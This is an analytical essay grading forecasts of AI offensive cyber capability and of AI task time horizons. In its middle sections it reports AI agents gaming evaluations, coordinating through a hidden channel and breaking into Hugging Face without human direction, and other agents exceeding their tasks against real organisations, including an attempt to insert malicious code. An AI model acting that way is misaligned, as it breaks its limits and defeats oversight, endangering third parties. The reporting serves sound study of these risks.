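In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the next two years. The NCSC thought AI would probably make exploit development and lateral movement (going from one machine in a network to the next) more efficient, but that "in the near term, these areas will continue to rely on human expertise". It expected AI to give states and organised criminals "minimal uplift" in lateral movement, and to give less skilled attackers none.

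The analysts made this judgement because they thought advanced uses of AI would require expertise, money and above all good training data, which only the most capable states were likely to have. Their reasoning did not depend on errors accumulating over a long attack. They also assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, and asked readers to keep that assumption under review.

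The next assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. The NCSC judged it "unlikely" that anyone would develop "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" by 2027, and stated without qualification that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." It expected them to automate parts of an attack, and warned that "technical surprise is likely".

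In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* lists the failures they had in mind. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and could not recover from simple errors without human help. In terms of the formula, this last failure means that the agents could not make use of their retries. The judgement also fitted the evidence from programming, where Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably do tasks that take a person about half an hour.

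They added that fully autonomous attacks from start to finish "have not been reported", according to Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks*. The headline ends with "yet" but omits the word "reliably", and the original statement is much harder to defend without that word.

The most careful official statement came a few weeks later. In March 2026 the NCSC published a post about what defenders should expect, which AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes as a collaboration between the two bodies. LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* summarises the weaknesses it listed:

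- models lost track of their work during long operations;
- they did much worse at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), cryptography and writing malware;
- they had difficulty with operations in which several processes ran at once;
- the same model with the same budget could get very different results from one run to the next;
- their activity set off noticeable security alerts.

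The post then said these weaknesses "aren't permanent barriers", because models were already improving quickly in all of these areas and even a little extra processing time or human help could produce large gains. It described the current limit, explained the reasons for it and warned readers not to rely on it. Neither of the NCSC's earlier assessments had done this as clearly.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

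Much of the evidence behind that post came from two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts inside the network without any passwords and has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, which include stealing credentials, reverse engineering and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a simulated industrial site, where the target is operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery.

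The best model of 18 months earlier had completed fewer than two steps of The Last Ones on average. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 15.6, and its best run reached step 22. Nobody had seen a complete attack in all that time, so a person who looked only at completions would have seen no progress at all. Then they began to appear:

| Model | Result published | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
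|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | Spring 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later result | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

The lower figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Each rate is based on only ten attempts, so none is precise. For six successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 88%.

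AI models took slightly longer to complete Cooling Tower. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI pointed out that this was poor evidence that the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A month later, the newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

Opus 4.6 got further with a larger computing budget, completing an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 15.6 with the full 100 million. A full run cost about £65. Extra tokens allow retries, and the testers' software also condensed the record of earlier work so that the agent could continue for longer, which should help keep it from losing track. AISI found that the newest models gained the most from larger budgets.

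These results also allow a rough check of the formula. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the run, a model that completed an average of 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did in the April test, would succeed at about 95% of steps and finish about 22% of its attacks. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies 46%, and Kimi K3 averaged 17, which implies 25%. In ten attempts each, Opus 4.6 would be expected to complete about two attacks and completed none, Mythos Preview about five and completed three, and Kimi K3 two or three and completed one.

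All three shortfalls are in the same direction, so although any one could be bad luck, probably either the later steps are harder than the early ones or the models get worse as they go on. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why it is hard to tell which. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The model may have lacked a skill that the step required, or it may have been unable to keep to a plan for that long. Trouble keeping to a plan would affect every long attack, but a missing skill at one step would be little evidence of how the model would do in others.

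By July, the two leading models nearly completed The Last Ones on average, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Results from another company, Irregular, suggest that this success was not limited to AISI's network. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 7 of 11 scenarios that require an attack from start to finish.

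Kimi K3 completed the attack only once, but that success matters because anyone can now download the model and run it on their own computer. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot AI released it later, and the company can't withdraw those copies or see how people use them. The first complete attack by any model had come three months earlier, though that model was far more reliable.

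A model can complete a range in ways the range's designers did not intend. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Some unintended routes should still count when judging a claim about attacks, because a real intruder may use any way in, but routes that depend on a fault in the test itself should not.

### What happens when somebody is watching

The lack of defenders in both ranges matters a great deal to the argument because the AI could fail and retry without risking detection. In a network with a security team, every failed attempt gives someone a chance to notice.

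The system that succeeds on 80% of its tries and has two retries per step would average about eight failed tries over 32 steps. If failures have no consequences, it completes 77% of its attacks. If each failure carries a 10% chance that a defender notices and ends the attack, it completes 38%. If a defender catches every failure, it completes 0.08%, the same figure the original formula gives. The argument from accumulating errors is therefore much stronger for closely monitored networks than for poorly monitored ones.

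AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The newer Zero Energy network also had no security team watching it when GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts.

An accident in July 2026 gives a little evidence about human defenders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which agents had open internet access and, in 10 of 122 runs, went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of real harm from any of the runs, but its investigators wrote that in several cases the margin had been narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".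 That one alert volunteer stopped one attack says little about what happens when agents approach many targets, because only one of the defenders has to be careless for an attack to succeed.

### A mostly automated intrusion

Two real incidents test the official statements more directly than the simulations do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese spies had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government bodies. AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in only at critical decision points. A few of the attacks succeeded.

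The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how well it would manage alone, so the percentage does not show that full automation was close. A little human help can greatly raise the success rate of a long attack. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of steps and cannot recover by itself, so that it completes 3% of 32-step attacks. If a person checks its work after every eighth step and has it repeat a failed stretch up to twice, it will complete 44%, although the person makes only a handful of decisions.

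The incident fits what the NCSC had written six months earlier, since skilled people automated much of the attack and stayed involved. It fits less well with the older expectation that advanced uses would depend on special training data, because these attackers used a commercial product that any programmer could buy.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events of 7 to 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Ryan Greenblatt is the Redwood researcher who wrote about easily tested programming tasks.

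On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of exploit development. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many of these had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and involved about 700 agents. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. In their written reasoning, the agents identified the attack as outside their task.

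No person directed any of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

The three researchers had only six days at OpenAI. The company could remove confidential information from their report, but they wrote that they had disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions. The records of agents' work, about 1,300 in all, were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The exact counts may therefore be slightly off, but the main finding, that hundreds of agents attacked a real company over more than a day without human direction, does not depend on them.

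The break-in also undermines the formula in a way that the simulations did not. The formula assumes that one agent works through the chain alone and that any failure ends the attempt. When agents share what they learn, only one of them has to succeed at each step. If each agent has a 5% chance of success at any step, a single agent has almost no chance of completing a 32-step attack. But if 100 such agents try every step independently and share each success, the group completes the attack 83% of the time.

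Real agents are less independent than that, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way. But Wijk and colleagues found a similar pattern. Agents on the message board reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results the others could use. A forecast based on how single agents fail would not have predicted this.

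The incident is weaker evidence about what ordinary attackers can do. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, in numbers that few criminals could pay for, and some used an internal model that the public could not buy. The incident also happened only once, and nobody knows how often a similar group of agents would succeed.

### Which official statements failed

The NCSC's statement of January 2024 mostly held for the two years it covered. Its claim about exploit development began to fail only in January 2026, at the end of that period, when Heelan's agents wrote exploits for a newly found flaw, though an expert had designed the experiment. On lateral movement, the first complete attack on The Last Ones came about three months after the two years ended. By 15 April 2026 the British government had changed its message. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote to business leaders that AI was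 becoming capable of work that "previously required rare expertise", Computer Weekly reported.

That assessment's conclusion held up better than its reasoning, which was that advanced attacks would depend on large private collections of data that only a few states had. Instead, general-purpose models from commercial companies completed the cyber ranges, and one of those models was soon free to download.

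The May 2025 assessment is harder to judge because it contains two claims. A single event cannot refute the forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely", though it can count against it. The sentence about skilled people was unhedged, and on the most natural reading the Hugging Face break-in disproved it 14 months after publication, because no person was in the loop. The sentence has not been disproved as a statement about reliable attacks on defended organisations, or about routine practice, since the attacks that the NCSC described in November 2026 still involved people using agents.

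There are two reasonable defences of the NCSC's claim, but both read it more narrowly than most readers in 2025 would have. One is that the break-in was not "advanced", a word the assessment does not define. Most of that summer's incidents at AI companies relied on simple means such as exposed passwords. The other is that the NCSC was writing about deliberate attackers, and nobody at OpenAI had meant to attack anyone. The assessment also warned of technical surprise, and that warning was correct.

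Bengio and colleagues were right about the systems of February 2026. Opus 4.6, the strongest of those AISI tested, completed none of its ten attacks, and their observation that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack remained true for another five months. As a description of AI in general, their statement went out of date in stages. By May the best model completed a long attack in six of ten attempts, still below AISI's 80% standard for reliability. By 1 December GPT-6.2 Astra had met that standard by succeeding in all twelve attempts on Zero Energy, at least in a simulation with no defenders. The length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was already doubling every few months in February, so a reader then had good reason to treat the statement as temporary.

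The March post needed the least correction. It correctly stated that no publicly available model had completed the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview's first complete attacks followed within weeks, as one would expect if the weaknesses it listed were temporary. Some of those weaknesses have persisted. Results were still inconsistent in May, when the newer version of Mythos Preview failed in four of ten attempts with the same budget. Tests on the ranges could not show whether agents had become better at avoiding detection, because the ranges had no defenders to respond to alerts.

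## Forecasts of how fast AI would improve

In March 2026 the NCSC warned that the weaknesses of AI attackers were temporary, but it did not estimate how long they would last. Others have given dates or numbers, and their forecasts are easier to grade than a bare statement that AI cannot do something, because we can measure how far off they were. Most recent forecasts about programming and security extend a trend in time horizons, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

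### How testers measure a time horizon

METR, the non-profit whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has a collection of well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

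*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵏ)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. When *t* = *H* the chance is one half, so *H* is the 50% time horizon. The number *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is *H* divided by 4^(1/*k*). It is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *k* is 1 and about a tenth if *k* is 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours might therefore be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to ten hours in the first case, or about four in the second. People who compare forecasts often overlook this difference.

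A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success varies among tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

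AISI applies a similar method, with its 80% standard and low token limit, to a narrower set of tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. The longest task would take a person 12 hours.

### Turning a trend into a date

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the date at which it will reach a given length is

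date = start + doubling time × log₂(target length / present length)

AISI's 16-minute estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released at the end of September 2025, can serve as the starting point. Eight hours is 30 times as long, so reaching it would take log₂(30), or about 4.9, doublings.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI models' time horizons were doubling every 8 months. At that rate, the 4.9 doublings needed to reach an eight-hour horizon would take 39 months, until around the start of 2029. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, which shortens the total to 23 months and moves the date to late summer 2027.

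In May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of its tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six and solved the last whenever AISI removed the limit. The two projections were therefore about 31 and 15 months too late. To improve this much in eight months, the length of tasks that AI could complete would have had to double every seven weeks.

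AISI made neither projection. It gave the 16-minute figure as an example of how to read its results, and said its trend line was neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Sonnet 4.5 may also have been below the line when it was released. But if the best model that autumn had a horizon of 30 minutes, the later projection would have moved only about four months earlier, far too little to close the gap.

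The result for Mythos Preview is also less certain than it looks. It rests on only six tasks, for which AISI had few human timings. A model that could solve 80% of all such tasks would solve all six about a quarter of the time, and the result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true share as low as 61%. Because the model scored close to 100% on the longest tasks available, AISI could not tell how quickly its reliability would fall on longer ones. Mythos Preview had probably passed eight hours, but it is unclear by how much.

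### Why the projections were late

A projection can go wrong because the present horizon is mismeasured or because the doubling time is wrong. An error in the horizon shifts the projected date by a fixed amount, while an error in the doubling time shifts it more the further away the target is.

METR's data allow an estimate of these errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analyst allowed for uncertainty in the human times, some of which rest on few attempts while others are guesses. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If AISI's timings are about as good, the error in the horizons would shift the eight-hour date by nearly six months, and the error in the doubling time would shift it by little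 more than two. Together they would explain about half of the 15-month miss, and the remainder suggests that progress sped up.

Even a steady trend might not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty, and found that it does not. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who measured the doubling time while models were improving from 2 minutes to 30 would overestimate how fast later progress would be. Most of the range from 16 minutes to 8 hours lies above 30 minutes, so this evidence would have suggested that the eight-hour model would come later than the formula predicts.

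AISI also checked how much its 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which corresponds to an eight-hour date between 20 and 25 months after Sonnet 4.5. That range greatly understates the uncertainty about the date, because it reflects only how well the line fits past models and doesn't allow for a change of speed. AISI's revision of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 was a better indication of the uncertainty, since it had moved the projected date by 16 months within a single winter.

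### METR's figures since 2025

In March 2025 METR researchers Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with several colleagues, reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. The best model then had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's later figures are much higher:

| Model | Date of METR's figure | 50% time horizon |
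|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one work week |

The last figure comes from an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time in that update as roughly 3.6 months, citing The Information.

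A 40-hour week is 48 times as long as 50 minutes, or 5.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would have reached a week after 39 months, in mid-2028. It took about 20 months, assuming that the reported week is a 50% horizon like the others. The 2025 paper's remark about acceleration in 2024 was therefore more useful to forecasters than the seven-month rate.

The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, but still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks in the November update are longer, but most of the figures for how long they take humans are estimates, so the increase from twelve hours to a week reflects changes in both the test and the model.

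### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, and the 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

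The January reasoning began with Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 because the recent pace might be faster than the long-run one. About 13 months separate the release of Opus 4.5 from the end of 2026, so each of the three figures corresponds to a doubling time:

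| Cotra's January forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling time implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 15 hours | 8.2 months |
| Median | 24 hours | 5.7 months |
| 80th percentile | 40 hours | 4.3 months |

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt had already estimated that year's doubling time at about 135 days, or 4.4 months, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). At that pace, the horizon would have been about 38 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra's forecast therefore gave only slightly more than a one-in-five chance that the recent pace would continue or speed up. The median gave too much weight to the long-run average.

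Opus 4.6 changed Cotra's mind. It came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take that number literally and gave more weight to the model's results on METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours. It solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

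METR's November figure of about a week is close to the top of the January range and less than half of the March guess. GPT-6.2 Astra and other newer models may do better before the year ends, so neither forecast can be fully judged yet. But the January median was clearly too low, by a factor of about 1.7 so far, and the March correction may have gone too far. Reaching 100 hours by the end of December would have required a doubling every three and a half months from the February figure, almost exactly the pace METR now reports. The shortfall may have arisen because the February figure was too high or because the tasks changed.

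One outcome near the edge of Cotra's range is normal and does not show that the range was too narrow. Outcomes should fall outside a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile four times in ten, so the range is too narrow only if they do so more often than that. Bias is a separate fault, which shows up when a forecaster's medians keep falling on the same side of what happens. Even several forecasts for the same year would not be enough to judge either fault, because a single acceleration would make all of them wrong in the same direction.

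Cotra also gave a reason why the formula might fail for very long tasks. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, since each step depends on the last. A month's work is easier to divide, and a project that takes years almost always consists of smaller pieces. If an agent could consistently do 80-hour tasks, teams of agents might make steady progress on projects of any size, and the time horizon would rise sharply without a comparable gain in skill. Cotra thought this probably would not work completely, because dividing a six-month project well enough for people who never see the whole might itself take two months. A colleague at METR suggested measuring instead how long a large human team would need.

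### The Safety Report's projection

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the limit of what programming agents could do reliably at tasks of about half an hour, and projected that AI would handle software projects lasting days by the end of the decade. If "days" means three eight-hour days, that is a 48-fold increase in task length. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, agents would get there in spring 2029, which fits the projection. However, AISI calculated from METR's results that the length of software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, agents would get there in early 2028.

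Whether AI has already reached this level depends on the success rate required. On METR's tasks, AI reached it in 2026 at a 50% success rate. At 80%, GPT-6 Astra's horizon might be between four and ten hours, if *k* is between 0.6 and 1. Three working days would then be one to three doublings away, and at 3.6 months per doubling, AI would get there during 2027. That would fit the projection, which allows any date before 2030, but a planner who expected this at the end of the decade would probably be late by two years or more.

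### Forecasts for 2025 that were too fast

AI has sometimes improved more slowly than forecasters thought it might. Greenblatt thought there were reasonable arguments for a large jump in 2025, with 50% horizons reaching eight hours by August, though this was not his median forecast. The main argument was that developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from automatic marking. They did expand it, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours that August. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than in Greenblatt's scenario.

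The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a larger set of predictions in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. One was that programming agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Anthropic's reported scores passed that level sometime between November 2025 and April 2026, so the prediction was probably five to nine months too early.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario, which they had helped write, with what happened. In February, they estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change predicted to take a year would take about 18 months. They reached that figure by grouping the predictions by type. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In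 July 2026, after more data arrived, they raised their estimate to about 75%.

The scenario did fairly well for such a detailed forecast, though it expected too much progress in 2025. AISI's trend and Cotra's January median led people to expect too little in 2026. Because the errors went in both directions, later forecasters had no constant bias to correct.

The same group then revised its forecasts repeatedly. It defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a leading developer would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for this was late 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median to the middle of 2028, largely because they had cut their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish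 of the group, gave an even chance that AI would be able to replace even the best human AI researchers before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that this would probably happen during 2027.

### When the doubling time itself changes

A METR investigation of Anthropic prompted the November revision. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its finding that the company's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's own contribution to the research was probably most of the reason the faster pace had lasted. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The public version omits most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

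If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each doubling may take less time than the one before, and the projection formula would no longer hold. If the first doubling takes 4.7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes 19 months instead of 23, and twenty doublings take 41 months instead of 94. Any target, however long, would be reached within 47 months, because the doubling times can't add up to more than that.

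Twenty doublings from 16 minutes is more than a century of working time, and the measure has little meaning at such lengths. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called this method's weaknesses "huge". Nobody knows what horizon, if any, would be enough for an AI to replace a software engineer, and experts disagree strongly about whether doubling times will get shorter. These disagreements can change a distant forecast by decades, but they matter much less for a target three or four doublings away, where the formula is most useful.

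### Surveys of AI researchers

Forecasters can also ask experts for dates instead of extending a trend. Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences several times since 2016. The first survey asked when AI would be able to do specific tasks, including writing short, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The median answer was about eight years, or 2024.

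OpenAI's Codex model could write many short Python functions from a description in 2021, though it often failed on the first try. By January 2024, Sanfilippo was finding that GPT-4's short scripts worked the first time. The researchers' forecast was therefore a few years too late for when AI could first write such code, but close to right for when it could do so dependably. This is impressive for a forecast made before language models could write any useful code.

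In the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, the combined forecasts gave each of two tasks at least an even chance of being done by AI without human help by 2028. The tasks were building a payment-processing website from scratch, and downloading a language model and training it further. Both are smaller jobs than the C compiler that Claude agents wrote in February 2026, so AI could probably do them by then, about two years ahead of the forecast.

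The answers about AI in general were much less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares the later surveys. In 2022 the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2060, almost the same as in 2016. A year later it was 2047. The median forecast for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between those two surveys.

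The forecast shifted by 13 years in one year, which suggests that the researchers had not expected anything like the progress of 2023. The 69-year gap between the 2023 forecasts for machines beating people at every task and for machines doing nearly every job is even harder to explain, because a machine that could do the first should be able to do the second. Sarma and colleagues add that changing the wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The respondents apparently had no settled view of when AI would surpass people.

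The surveyed researchers gave wide ranges. The 2023 survey put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Nothing up to December 2026 contradicts this, and even an arrival in 2027 would be only a mild surprise by the survey's own figures. A reader who remembered only the median would think the researchers were much more confident than they were. Their estimates for programming tasks were more useful because the dates were only a few years away and anyone could tell whether AI had done the task.

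### Test tasks and ordinary work

All of the time-horizon forecasts concern tasks that a computer can grade automatically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (November 2026) compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published about how their staff use AI. Faisal reports that, at 80% success, the time horizon for this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, and those from the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long.

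Part of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam estimated these models' horizons from a general index of benchmark results instead of using METR's own measurements. Some employee requests are also impossible, or too vague for anyone to satisfy. If 15% of requests are like that, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses both objections and still thinks the charts are misleading.

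METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored much lower when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its models do less well on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original ones. These findings do not undermine Cotra's forecasts, which covered only the kind of task in METR's collection. But the evidence does not support using the same numbers to predict that AI would soon do a week of an employee's ordinary work.

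Naam's finding about growth is more damaging to the projections than the gap is. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did, so the gap between ordinary work and the tests was widening. If the gap had stayed at a factor of 33, ordinary work would reach the tests' current level after five more doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but if the pattern continues, METR's doubling time will be the wrong number to put into the formula for most programming jobs. It may still be reasonable for writing exploits, which either work or don't.

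## Predictions that came too early, and limits that have held

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast about AI programming that proved too early. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added more tentatively that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

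Amodei also said programmers would still decide what the program was for, make the main design decisions, ensure the new code worked with other people's, and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to take over these "little islands" eventually, but gave no date.

Later accounts left some of this out. Fortune (2025) wrote that AI would produce 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption turned Amodei's tentative remark about twelve months into a flat prediction. A year later, *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* judged him by that stronger version, citing AI shares of about 25% at Google in late 2024 and 30% at Microsoft in mid-2025. Both figures were far below 90%, but neither measures the share at the deadline, and Google's predates the prediction.

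### What was true at the deadline

The six months ended in September 2025. If "the code" means all the code that programmers produce, the prediction failed by a wide margin. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F.

Amodei defended a narrower reading. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, and Amodei replied, "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, estimates the shares a little over seven months after the prediction:

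| What counts as "the code" | Share written by AI |
|---|---|
| Code merged into shared projects, on a minority of Anthropic's teams | about 90% |
| Code merged into shared projects, across Anthropic | about 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | probably closer to 90% than to 50% |

Only the last reading comes close to making the prediction correct, and few listeners would have had it in mind. Redwood Research expected Anthropic as a whole to reach 90% AI-written merged code between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after Amodei spoke. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so for those companies the prediction was probably only months too early.

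There does not seem to be a reliable count for the rest of the world. In February 2026, METR estimated that about 4% of changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, came from Claude Code. That figure excludes other AI tools.

Redwood Research interpreted the prediction as giving about a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months. Someone who gives such odds should be wrong about one time in three, so this miss alone is weak evidence of bad judgement. The later claim that the prediction was "absolutely true" is harder to excuse.

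The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of what it contributes. If programmers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI takes over nine-tenths of that work, they save 27% of their time and become about 1.4 times as productive, not ten times. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write themselves, which raises AI's share without adding much value. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20–40% in autumn 2025, when AI probably wrote most of their merged code.

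That article mainly discusses a much larger forecast. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research gave this a 6% chance and proposed to call the forecast wrong if AI plainly could not run AI research without people by July 2027. The forecast has not come true so far. In September 2026, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5.2, a new Anthropic model, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

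Redwood Research was right to doubt Amodei's dates, but it underestimated how fast AI would improve. It extended METR's trend to predict a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, and METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra in November was about a work week.

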